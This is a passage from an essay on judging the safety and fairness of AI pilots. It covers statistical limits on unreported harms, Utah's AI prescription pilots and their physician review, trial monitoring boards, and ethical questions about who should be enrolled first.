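When *n* is large, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 100 people go through a pilot without a harm, the pilot can't rule out a rate as high as about 3%, though the true rate may well be much lower.

The rule assumes that every harm gets into the record. If only a share *r* does, the limit rises to:

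3 ÷ (n × r)

If the benefits agency receives no reports of harm from 1,000 claimants, it could rule out a harm rate above 0.3% if every harm is reported, but only rates above 3% if a tenth are. Both figures hold only if harms to different claimants are independent. Software that misreads one kind of payslip will harm everyone who has that kind, so even a large pilot would miss the problem if none of its claimants had such payslips.

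### Utah's prescription pilots

In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne. Patients are adults who sign up for the company's app, which costs $4.99 a month and up (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, the AI prescribes by itself for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, every day. In the third, a physician checks a sample once a week.

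Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach the pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

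Suppose the reviewers find no dangerous prescriptions. The table shows the highest rate of dangerous prescriptions still compatible with that result, depending on how many of them the reviewers would recognise.

| Patients reviewed | Reviewers spot all | Reviewers spot half | Reviewers spot one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first gate) | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 500 (Nolla, second gate) | 0.6% | 1.2% | 6% |
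| 1,250 (Doctronic, second gate) | 0.24% | 0.48% | 2.4% |

Nolla's AI can choose only from approved treatment plans, offers no pills and turns away severe acne, so its 3% limit is less alarming than it sounds. When it starts prescribing by itself, a physician should find a bad choice within about a day. Most mistakes would leave a patient with some sore skin. Doctronic's drug list includes apixaban, a blood thinner. A wrong renewal of that drug could cause a serious bleed or a stroke, so even a 0.24% rate of such errors would be worrying.

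Physicians can spot a mistake before it hurts anyone, which patients usually can't do. If the AI prescribes a retinoid cream to a woman who has written that she is pregnant, she may have no symptoms to report, but a physician should see the problem at once because doctors generally advise against retinoids in pregnancy. Physician review also covers patients who would never complain. In the formula, *r* becomes the share of dangerous prescriptions that physicians recognise, which ought to be far higher than the share of patients who would report a problem.

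Physicians can miss problems too. They see the same photographs and answers as the AI, so if the woman didn't mention her pregnancy, both will miss it. They also don't see the rash that appears three weeks later. Someone who has agreed with 95 drafts in a row may read the 96th less carefully. Nolla says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. At that rate, there would be up to four disagreements in the first 100 patients, which could all be trivial differences of taste or include one serious mistake. One of the physicians overseeing the pilot is also the company's chief medical adviser.

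Reviewing a sample catches common mistakes but often misses rare ones. If Doctronic's AI made ten dangerous renewals in a month, a 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample would have a 65% chance. Physicians could improve those odds without extra work by sampling blood thinners more heavily than low-risk items on the list, such as vitamin C.

### What opens the gate in Utah

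The number of patients determines when Utah's reviewers have seen enough cases, but not what counts as a good result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists the measures for each phase, including how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree with it, how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, and how satisfied patients are. The company's plan gives no passing score for any of them. It also doesn't say whether a higher approval rate is better, which is odd because a rise could mean that the AI is improving or that it is becoming careless.

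Choosing a number is hard, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists decisions about acceptable risk among the areas with unresolved problems for the most capable AI systems. But renewing a prescription is a much narrower task, and Utah could have named a limit, such as no more than one seriously wrong renewal in the first 1,250 patients. Without a limit, each side can interpret the same results as it likes.

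The agreement also requires Doctronic to report complaints and any harm to health "of which Participant becomes aware", but it doesn't require the company to contact patients and ask. Patients get a phone number or web address for complaining directly to the state, and they can ask for a human physician at any point. After the first two phases, though, the record will depend much more on what patients notice.

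About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Physicians had disagreed with the AI in some cases, and Doctronic rated the risk in those cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. The pilot was still in its first phase, and the office wrote that it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions.

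Premise 4 is therefore mostly wrong about Utah so far. The state collects physicians' reviews as well as complaints, and it did not treat the lack of incidents as proof of safety, unlike the Australian officials who treated silence as agreement in the Robodebt pilot. But the company supplies most of the evidence. According to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies in the program send it monthly data reports. A company that wants to reach the next phase has little reason to look for problems.

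Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah law from 24 November that would define review as "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific person before it reaches them. Only the first of Nolla's three stages meets that definition.

### Does evidence carry over to looser supervision?

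A closely supervised pilot shows how safe the system and its supervisors are together. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) therefore treats the same AI tool as a different case whenever its powers, human checks, volume of work or users change. Under this framework, evidence from a pilot with strong human review never counts towards approving the tool with weaker review. A board also gives no credit to a company's own reports when judging whether a safeguard works.

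He illustrates the point with an invented tool that handles refunds. It makes an unsafe payment in 1% of cases, and each costs the company $200. The company will tolerate losses of $300,000 a year. Its staff can review 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe payments they see.

| | Pilot | After expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 300 | 1,644 |
| Yearly loss with no review | $219,000 | $1,200,120 |
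| Share of unsafe payments the company must stop | 0% | 75% |
| Share its reviewers would stop | 85% | 31% |
| Yearly loss with review | $32,850 | $827,820 |

The reviewers have time for every case in the pilot but only a little more than a third of cases after it, when they stop 0.85 × 600 ÷ 1,644, or 31%. The pilot would have met the company's limit even without reviewers, so its success couldn't show whether they were good enough for the expansion.

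Srivastava suggests testing reviewers by planting mistakes and counting how many they catch. If they catch all of 29 planted mistakes, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of mistakes of that kind. If they catch all of 59, it can be equally confident that they catch at least 95%. Both figures come from the rule of three, which estimates the highest plausible miss rate as 3 divided by the number of planted mistakes. The benefits agency could add 59 wrong drafts to its caseworkers' queues, provided it stopped any they missed from reaching claimants. This would measure how well caseworkers catch those mistakes, but not how often the assistant makes them.

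The strict rule would stop Utah from using the first stage of Nolla's pilot to justify the third. That is right for harm to patients, because physicians intercept bad prescriptions in the first stage and nobody learns what harm they would have done. The rule seems too strict for the AI's mistakes. A physician who corrects three prescriptions out of 100 learns something about how often the software makes mistakes, and that remains true after the physician stops checking, as long as the patients and the software stay much the same.

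All of Srivastava's cases are synthetic, and he acknowledges that nobody has tested his thresholds in a real organisation. His gate also takes the rate of unsafe payments as given. A company can often work out that rate from its own accounts, since it loses the money itself, but the benefits agency can't, because the claimants lose the money and the agency hears about it only if they complain.

### Ways to correct the record

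An agency can correct a biased record in several ways, and the costs differ widely. The figures below are rough guesses for the pilot of 1,000 claimants.

| Method | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Active follow-up: phone people and ask | 250 hours for everyone, 50 for a sample of 200 | Harms that people haven't noticed or are afraid to mention |
| Record linkage: match cases to other databases | Legal agreements and set-up, then little per person | Harms that leave no trace in a database |
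| Independent case audit: outsiders redo a random sample of cases | 200 hours for 200 files | Errors in what went into the file, and what the mistake did to the person |
| Comparison group: some people keep the old service | Running two systems at once | Harms that both services cause, and differences too small for the numbers |
| Reweighting: adjust results to match later users | A few days of an analyst's time | Groups that weren't in the pilot |

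If the agency in the worked example phoned everyone in group A and found 90% of the harms, it would count 36 people instead of 4, a rate of 3.6%. Phoning a random sample of 200 would find about seven. With seven out of 200, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 7.1%. That range is wide, but it excludes anything under 0.5%, so fifty hours of calls would have been enough to stop the expansion.

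The 3.6% is too high as a forecast, however, because group A will make up only a fifth of later users. To reweight it, the agency multiplies it by 0.2 and gets 0.72%. That is the harm that group A alone will contribute, so the total has to be above the 0.5% limit even if the assistant never harms anyone in group B. To get the full figure, the agency needs calls to some people in group B as well. If these find a rate of 0.9%, the sum is:

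(0.2 × 3.6% + 0.8 × 0.9%) ÷ 0.9 = 1.6%

Dividing by 0.9 allows for the harms that the calls miss. The agency would have to estimate that figure, perhaps by auditing the files of people it had phoned. Reweighting is the cheapest method in the table, but it can't replace the others. Reweighting the raw reports gives 0.56%, which matches the rate reported in the representative pilot but is still far too low.

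Auditors find mistakes that claimants don't notice. The original benefits pilot logged 12 errors, and its limits were 20 for pausing and 50 for stopping. If auditors recheck 200 of the 1,000 files and find errors in 12 of them, the pilot probably produced about 60 errors. Allowing for chance, the number could be from about 30 to 100. That range is enough to reject expansion, but not to choose between pausing and stopping. The auditors should work out each payment before they see the assistant's answer, since people who have seen an answer tend to agree with it.

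Record linkage covers everyone and doesn't depend on people remembering a harm or daring to report it. If the agency can get employers' payroll figures, it can search for claimants whose recorded income is double their real pay. But the figures must measure the same thing over the same period, and Robodebt's often did not.

Voluntary reports sometimes reveal a harm without any of these methods. In 1998 American doctors began giving babies RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea. In the trials before approval, five of 10,054 vaccinated babies had a rare bowel blockage, compared with one of 4,633 on placebo, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the blockage after about 1.5 million doses. Health officials recommended suspending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that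 October. Studies using hospital and vaccination records later confirmed the link.

The 15 reports were enough because the illness was severe and unusual, it usually began soon after vaccination, and doctors as well as parents could report it. These conditions don't hold for a benefit payment that is £150 too low.

A comparison group can instead show whether the new system is worse than the old one, even with poor reporting, as long as people in both groups report harms at the same rate. If 10% of harms are reported in each group, a system that does twice as much harm will still produce about twice as many reports. But poor reporting means the pilot has to be much larger. To have an 80% chance of telling a harm rate of 4% from one of 2%, the agency needs about 1,100 people in each group if it finds every harm, and nearly 12,000 if it finds one in ten. Auditing or phoning a few thousand people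 would usually cost less than enrolling another 20,000.

### Who can stop a trial

The people who run a drug trial have reasons to continue it, because they have spent years on it and their income or reputation may depend on the result. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring board, made up mostly of physicians and statisticians with no stake in the drug. In most such trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, but the board can see the results for each group while the trial is running. It can recommend stopping early if the drug is harming patients, is clearly working or has no realistic chance of working.

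The board judges the results against rules that the trial's designers wrote beforehand. These rules have to be strict, because someone who checks the results often enough will find a difference that is only luck. If two treatments are equally good, checking five times at the usual 5% threshold raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. A common rule allows early stopping only when chance alone would produce such a large difference less than once in 1,000 trials. Boards often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

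In the late 1980s an American trial tested drugs for irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors already prescribed two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they made the heartbeat more regular. In April 1989 the trial's board recommended stopping both. By the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. All the patients had damaged hearts, so a single death would hardly have surprised a doctor. Finding out that the drugs were killing people required comparing the two groups, because a complaint line would not have shown it.

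Monitoring boards usually only advise the trial's sponsor, which also appoints and pays them. Trials stopped early because a drug appears to work tend to produce inflated estimates of its benefit. FDA regulations require an independent monitoring board only for emergency research on patients who can't consent, such as people who arrive unconscious. Outside oversight there partly makes up for the missing consent, and the same reasoning would apply to an AI pilot that people can't refuse.

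An AI tool in a formal clinical trial can have a board, as a drug trial can. Outside such trials, Utah's medical licensing board looks similar. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, and the state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the normal standard of care. It adds that the licensing board is only advisory and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks.

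The refusal was reasonable for the first phase, and the board objected to the idea of AI renewing prescriptions without enough oversight, not to any results. But a monitoring board in a drug trial would have seen the data before being asked for its opinion and would have had a written rule for when to stop, and Utah's doctors had neither. The state has since invited them to look at pilot data as it comes in, including how often physicians agree with the AI. The office that negotiated the agreement with Doctronic still decides whether the pilot continues, and the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to step in.

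Utah's newer pilots have more outside scrutiny. Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that the program includes independent evaluators. The state has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows state-approved auditors to receive patient data without names. These evaluators could do much of what a monitoring board does if they get the data while the pilot is running and can make their advice public.

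An organisation can also stop a pilot without a board, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. An agency that is less sure it would stop could ask three outsiders to oversee the benefits pilot. In week four, eight weeks before the agency's own board was due to meet, they would audit 100 random files and halt the pilot if six or more contained an error. If the true error rate were 2%, an unlucky sample would trigger a halt less than 2% of the time. If it were 6%, they would halt the pilot slightly more than half the time.

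## When it is fair to ask some people to go first

Measuring a pilot's harms accurately and sharing its risk fairly are separate tasks. Suppose the benefits agency audits all 1,000 files in its pilot, so the board knows how many claimants the assistant harmed. The risk still fell on people who happened to claim at the office with a keen manager. Drawing 1,000 claimants by lottery from all forty offices would share the risk more fairly, but the agency could still learn very little if it then waited for complaints instead of auditing the files.

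### Four requirements

MacKay and Saylor argue in *Four Faces of Fair Subject Selection* that choosing participants fairly for clinical research involves four separate requirements. These concern how the choice distributes knowledge, benefits to participants, burdens on participants, and risks to everyone else. In *Fair Subject Selection in Clinical and Social Scientific Research*, MacKay applies the requirements to social research as well.

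| Requirement | Meaning | Example from the benefits pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Fair inclusion | The study covers enough kinds of people for its findings to benefit society fairly | Claimants with irregular wages take part, because the assistant may misread their payslips |
| Fair opportunity | If taking part is likely to leave people better off, everyone suitable has a fair chance to join | If the assistant shortens the wait for a decision, claimants at other offices can join too |
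| Fair burden sharing | If taking part is likely to leave people worse off, the burden doesn't fall mainly on the disadvantaged | Claimants with savings go before those who would miss their rent |
| Fair distribution of third-party risks | The choice of participants doesn't put unfair risks on outsiders | The agency avoids tenants whose landlords depend on a single rent |

Fair opportunity applies to people whom taking part is likely to leave better off, and fair burden sharing applies to those it is likely to leave worse off. Both can therefore apply in one pilot, but not to the same person. A claimant with a steady wage may get a faster decision from the assistant, while one with irregular wages may lose part of a payment.

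Other requirements conflict. To learn whether the assistant misreads irregular wages, the agency must include people who have them, even though they may be the least able to cope with a mistake. Protecting people outside a trial can also shift the burden from some potential participants to others. Researchers planning to infect volunteers with the Zika virus suggested leaving out healthy men, who could bear the risk well but were more likely than women to infect their sexual partners.

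MacKay and Saylor allow some unfairness in selection under three conditions:

- It significantly advances one of the researchers' purposes.
- The researchers have no fairer way to do this that wouldn't burden them unduly.
- The purpose matters more than those it frustrates, and outweighs any wrong done to the people treated unfairly.

MacKay and Saylor think researchers should usually give priority to producing knowledge that benefits society fairly, which means including groups that differ in ways that affect the results. In a trial of a promising prostate cancer drug, researchers could turn away some otherwise healthy patients to make room for patients with other illnesses, because the drug may work differently in them. Researchers could also ask people who already have heavy burdens to take on another. But MacKay and Saylor would exclude anyone facing an unacceptably high risk, however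 much researchers could learn, and anyone whose participation would put unfair risks on outsiders.

Schaefer (2020), in *Context is needed when assessing fair subject selection*, objects to a fixed order of priority and would let the balance depend on each study's value, design and risks. That flexibility also makes it easier for an organisation to find a reason for the choice it already wanted to make. MacKay acknowledges that the ranking was designed for clinical research with competent adults and may not suit other studies. Unlike the housing claimants, participants in such research have normally consented.

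The ranking can justify a pilot only if the researchers are likely to learn something from it, and they are unlikely to if few people use the complaints line.

### Protect vulnerable people or include them?

The conflict between inclusion and burden sharing leads to a dilemma with four premises:

1. A system can harm vulnerable people in ways that tests on other people don't reveal.
2. The same mistake tends to hurt vulnerable people more.
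3. If a pilot leaves them out, their harms come to light only after full release, when many more of them are at risk.
4. If a pilot includes them, some will suffer harms that other people could have borne more easily.

Vulnerable people therefore seem to be at risk whatever the agency does. The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, a code of medical ethics that the World Medical Association (WMA) first adopted in 1964, tells researchers to weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable groups against the harms of including them. It also calls for specific support and protection for those who take part.

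In the earlier example, the assistant harmed 4% of claimants with irregular wages, who made up a fifth of all claimants. If the agency released it to all 200,000 claimants, it would harm 1,600 people. A representative pilot of 1,000 would include 200 people with irregular wages and harm about eight of them. Harming eight people is far better than harming 1,600, but the pilot prevents the wider harm only if the agency detects the problem. If a tenth of those harmed report it, there is a 45% chance that the log will contain no reports from this group. If the agency phones everyone and finds 90% of the harms, the chance of finding none in this group falls below 0.1%.

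Some of the premises are weaker than others. The first is false for some systems, since a fault that crashes an app on every phone will show up whoever tests it. But it held for Universal Credit, whose early pilot included very few tenants. The third premise assumes that only a live pilot can reveal the harm, and the fourth assumes that the agency can't prevent or repair it in time, but both assumptions are often false.

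### Ways to reduce the risk

An organisation could start with people who can bear a loss. Anthropic did something like this when it asked for browser testers whose computers held nothing especially sensitive. MacKay (2016), in *Fair subject selection in clinical research*, argues that researchers should treat candidates equally unless the science or the candidates' own medical interests require otherwise. He rejects choosing participants to minimise total risk, which would exclude people simply because they are more susceptible to harm. His objection is strongest when taking part is likely to help, because exclusion then denies people a likely benefit. It is weaker when the first version of a tool will probably make many mistakes. Starting with people who have savings is then reasonable, provided the organisation doesn't treat their results as evidence about people who have none.

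Piloting AI on low-stakes decisions can protect people without excluding them. In *A Line in the Sand*, Adler, Antoine and Varshney recommend keeping even small AI pilots out of jails and prisons where possible, and using AI for tasks such as finding services for defendants instead of deciding whether to detain them. They also want developers to test a system on realistic or artificial cases before using it on anyone.

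In *Four Ways to Ensure Ethical Experimentation with AI in the Public Sector*, Esposito, Gaudet and Leadholm (2024) describe a similar plan for a tool that suggests which American families qualify for benefits. Their company, Nava, planned to test it first with navigators, the professionals who help people apply. Caseworkers would also check anyone the tool judged ineligible, because wrongly turning a family away is worse than wrongly suggesting that it apply. But navigators will catch mistakes that a family would believe, so good results with them don't show that families could safely use the tool alone.

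The benefits agency could run its assistant silently on live claims from every group while caseworkers decided the claims as before. Comparing the two sets of decisions would reveal the wage mistake without cutting anyone's payment. This would resolve much of the dilemma, because the people most likely to be misjudged would be included in the test but not at risk from the assistant's mistakes. But a silent test can't show whether caseworkers will trust the drafts too much, and Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check shows that a system can still behave differently once it goes live.

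When the live pilot starts, the agency could add vulnerable claimants last, phone them after each payment, and have a caseworker recalculate any reduction by hand before it takes effect. These extra protections would end with the pilot, so the agency would also have to log the mistakes they prevented.

### Should people be paid to take the risk?

*The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of payment in clinical trials. Reimbursement covers expenses such as travel, compensation makes up for time and inconvenience, and an incentive is extra money meant to persuade people to join. The paper cites a survey of 610 American research-ethics professionals, in which 97% accepted reimbursing healthy volunteers but only 58% accepted using money to motivate them.

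Al and colleagues would allow small incentives but not large ones, and suggest a limit of €100 until there is better evidence. They are concerned that people who don't want to take part will do so because they need the money, and that most of these people will be poor. They aren't persuaded by the common worry that money blinds people to danger, since studies suggest it doesn't and that large payments may even make people more cautious. They are also unsure that smaller payments would reduce lying, because higher pay didn't increase it in the flu-vaccine experiment.

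Others hope that higher payments would spread the burden more fairly. *Paying for Fairness?* (MacKay and Walker, 2021) discusses a proposal by Fernandez Lynch and others on paying volunteers whom researchers deliberately infect with the COVID-19 virus, including the idea that incentives could help distribute the burdens of research justly. The philosopher Ana Iltis has argued that because Phase I trials pay little, researchers end up recruiting disadvantaged people. Both sides want to avoid putting the burden on the poor, but they disagree about who would sign up if the pay rose. Researchers could test this by advertising the same study at two rates of pay and comparing applicants' incomes.

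The argument about unwilling participants is a less convincing reason for a low limit. Many people do unpleasant or dangerous jobs only because they need the money, and the usual response is safety rules and decent wages, not a cap on pay. Al and colleagues reply to the charge of exploitation that participants are owed compensation for their time and trouble, but not an incentive on top. That distinction is fair, and it means a company couldn't use the €100 limit to justify underpaying testers.

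An incentive makes no sense for the housing claimants, because nobody is asking them to join. The agency could still compensate them for the risk and for the time they spend correcting mistakes. This would make the pilot less unfair, but they would be no freer to refuse it.

### The case for piloting on people in need

People in need may have the most to gain from a new service. A claimant who can't pay the rent until a decision arrives benefits more from a faster decision than someone with savings does. If an agency leaves such people out of pilots for years to protect them, they live with the old service's delays and mistakes for longer.

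In slides for a 2019 talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argues that organisations with "captive audiences", such as health systems, schools and governments, often have an ethical obligation to experiment. They impose policies on people without knowing the effects, and they could find out. An assistant that harms 1.6% of claimants would harm about 16 people in a representative pilot of 1,000, and 3,200 if the agency gave it to all 200,000 at once. Nobody consents in either case, so the pilot seems clearly better.

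This is a good argument against releasing a system to everyone untested, but not against leaving things as they are. If caseworkers make fewer mistakes than the assistant, the 16 people would have been better off without the pilot. The argument also fails if the organisation does not intend to act on bad results. Australia's Robodebt pilot protected nobody, because the department went ahead despite the results. Meyer's argument does not justify testing on the people least able to object, either, when a random draw would limit the damage just as well.

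### Why people object to experiments

Meyer's talk drew on a paper with the same title (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019), which reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that he had the precautions printed on doctors' badges, others that he put up posters, and a third group that he randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges averaged 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment only 2.74.

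Seven other scenarios produced smaller differences. The last column adds the shares of people who objected to each policy.

| Scenario | Object to policy A | Object to policy B | Object to testing A against B | A and B added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 24.3% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
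| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 19.3% |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 34.7% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 39.9% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 39.5% |

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn explain why that column matters in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019). Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. If an experiment serves everyone one or the other at random, 60% will object, though none of them dislikes experiments. Objections to the two policies could therefore account for at most their sum, and objections to the experiment exceed that sum only for poverty relief, by 0.3 percentage points. Dietvorst and colleagues also estimated how people would have rated whichever policy they liked less. The average across the seven scenarios was 3.44, about the same as the 3.48 for the experiments.

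Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) responded in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by having 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. About a quarter objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert example can't explain. But while 44% ranked the experiment worst, 37% ranked it best.

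The result also depends on how researchers ask. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) describes seven replications with 5,200 people in total. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, only the exact repeat of an earlier study found experiment aversion. The other six changed details such as the wording, the countries or the choice of answers. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that the exact repeat confirms the original finding, and they question whether the altered studies justify rejecting it.

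A later study by Meyer's group again found more aversion than enthusiasm. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public. Depending on the scenario, 28 to 57% rated the experiment below both alternatives and 6 to 35% rated it above both. On average, respondents showed little aversion to trials of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because everyone knew that doctors didn't yet know what worked.

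People may also choose an experiment they don't approve of. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about a program that helps low-income households replace old fridges. Only 39% of one group judged an experiment the most moral option. Another group made choices that could decide what happened to 200 real households, and 72% of them chose the experiment, as did 67% of 75 policy-makers and practitioners. The stakes were low, since the households got either a letter or a reminder inside the fridge. Participants could also earn money later by predicting the results, so they had a personal reason to want the information.

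These studies suggest that a sizeable minority dislikes experiments as such, at least in some settings, and that this needn't stop an agency from running one. They provide less guidance on whether a particular pilot is fair, because most of the scenarios compared two options that people generally found acceptable, unlike a tool that might cut someone's rent money.

Participants' written comments are more relevant. In four of the original studies, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone. Meyer and colleagues rightly call this inconsistent, but people could make their views consistent by asking for more say in untested policies instead of less say in experiments.

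### Three invented cases

A free clinic for uninsured patients wants to try AI-led visits, with a doctor approving each treatment. Of its 600 patients, 400 would otherwise wait three months to see anyone, and 200 already have an appointment with a doctor next week. The 400 will probably be better off with the AI, so they should have a fair chance of a place, perhaps by lottery if there aren't enough places. Moving the other 200 to the AI would probably make them worse off, so the clinic should let them keep their appointments.

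Whether it is fair to include the clinic's patients depends on whom the developer plans to serve. If it wants to serve uninsured people, it has to learn how the tool works for patients with no medical records. If it plans to sell the tool only to private hospitals, the clinic's patients would bear the risk for other people's benefit. A missed case of tuberculosis could also infect other people in a patient's shelter, so the clinic should keep its ordinary checks for infectious diseases. Patients who try the AI should keep their place in the queue for a doctor.

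In the second case, a company pays 500 volunteers €80 a month to test an AI agent that books restaurant tables. The company treats the testers fairly, because they know the risks, are paid and can leave at any time. But the agent sometimes books the wrong evening, which leaves the restaurant with an empty table. If the testers make 2,000 bookings a month, 3% go wrong and each wrong booking costs a restaurant €70, the restaurants lose €4,200 a month. The company doesn't compensate them, although it pays the testers a total of €40,000 a month.

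The company could make this fairer by inviting restaurants to join the test and covering their losses, rather than by paying testers more. This would cost about a tenth of what it spends on testers. The company would also learn about mistakes that testers miss because they weren't planning to go out that evening. Compensation would not be enough if the agent were driving a car, because a pedestrian might be killed.

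In the third case, the owner of a payment app with 10 million users gives a new fraud filter to a random 1% of them. Everyone has the same chance of going first, which is fairer than picking customers who rarely complain. Still, a random choice may seem unfair to the people it disadvantages. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes trials in Kenya and South Africa that gave money to randomly chosen people. Some of those who got nothing thought the division was unfair.

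A mistake can also harm some users more than others, even if everyone is equally likely to experience one. Suppose the filter wrongly freezes 500 of the 100,000 accounts for two days. Most owners can use another bank card, but 50 keep all their money in the app and can't buy food. A random slice may include too few people from small groups to reveal errors that affect them. If 2,000 users receive their wages from abroad, only about 20 will be in the test. If the filter wrongly freezes 5% of such accounts, there is a 36% chance that it freezes none of those 20.

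The company could draw extra users from that group to learn more about it. Staff could phone users who keep all their money in the app before any freeze takes effect. Those users would stay in the test, and the company could count the filter's mistakes without leaving anyone unable to buy food.
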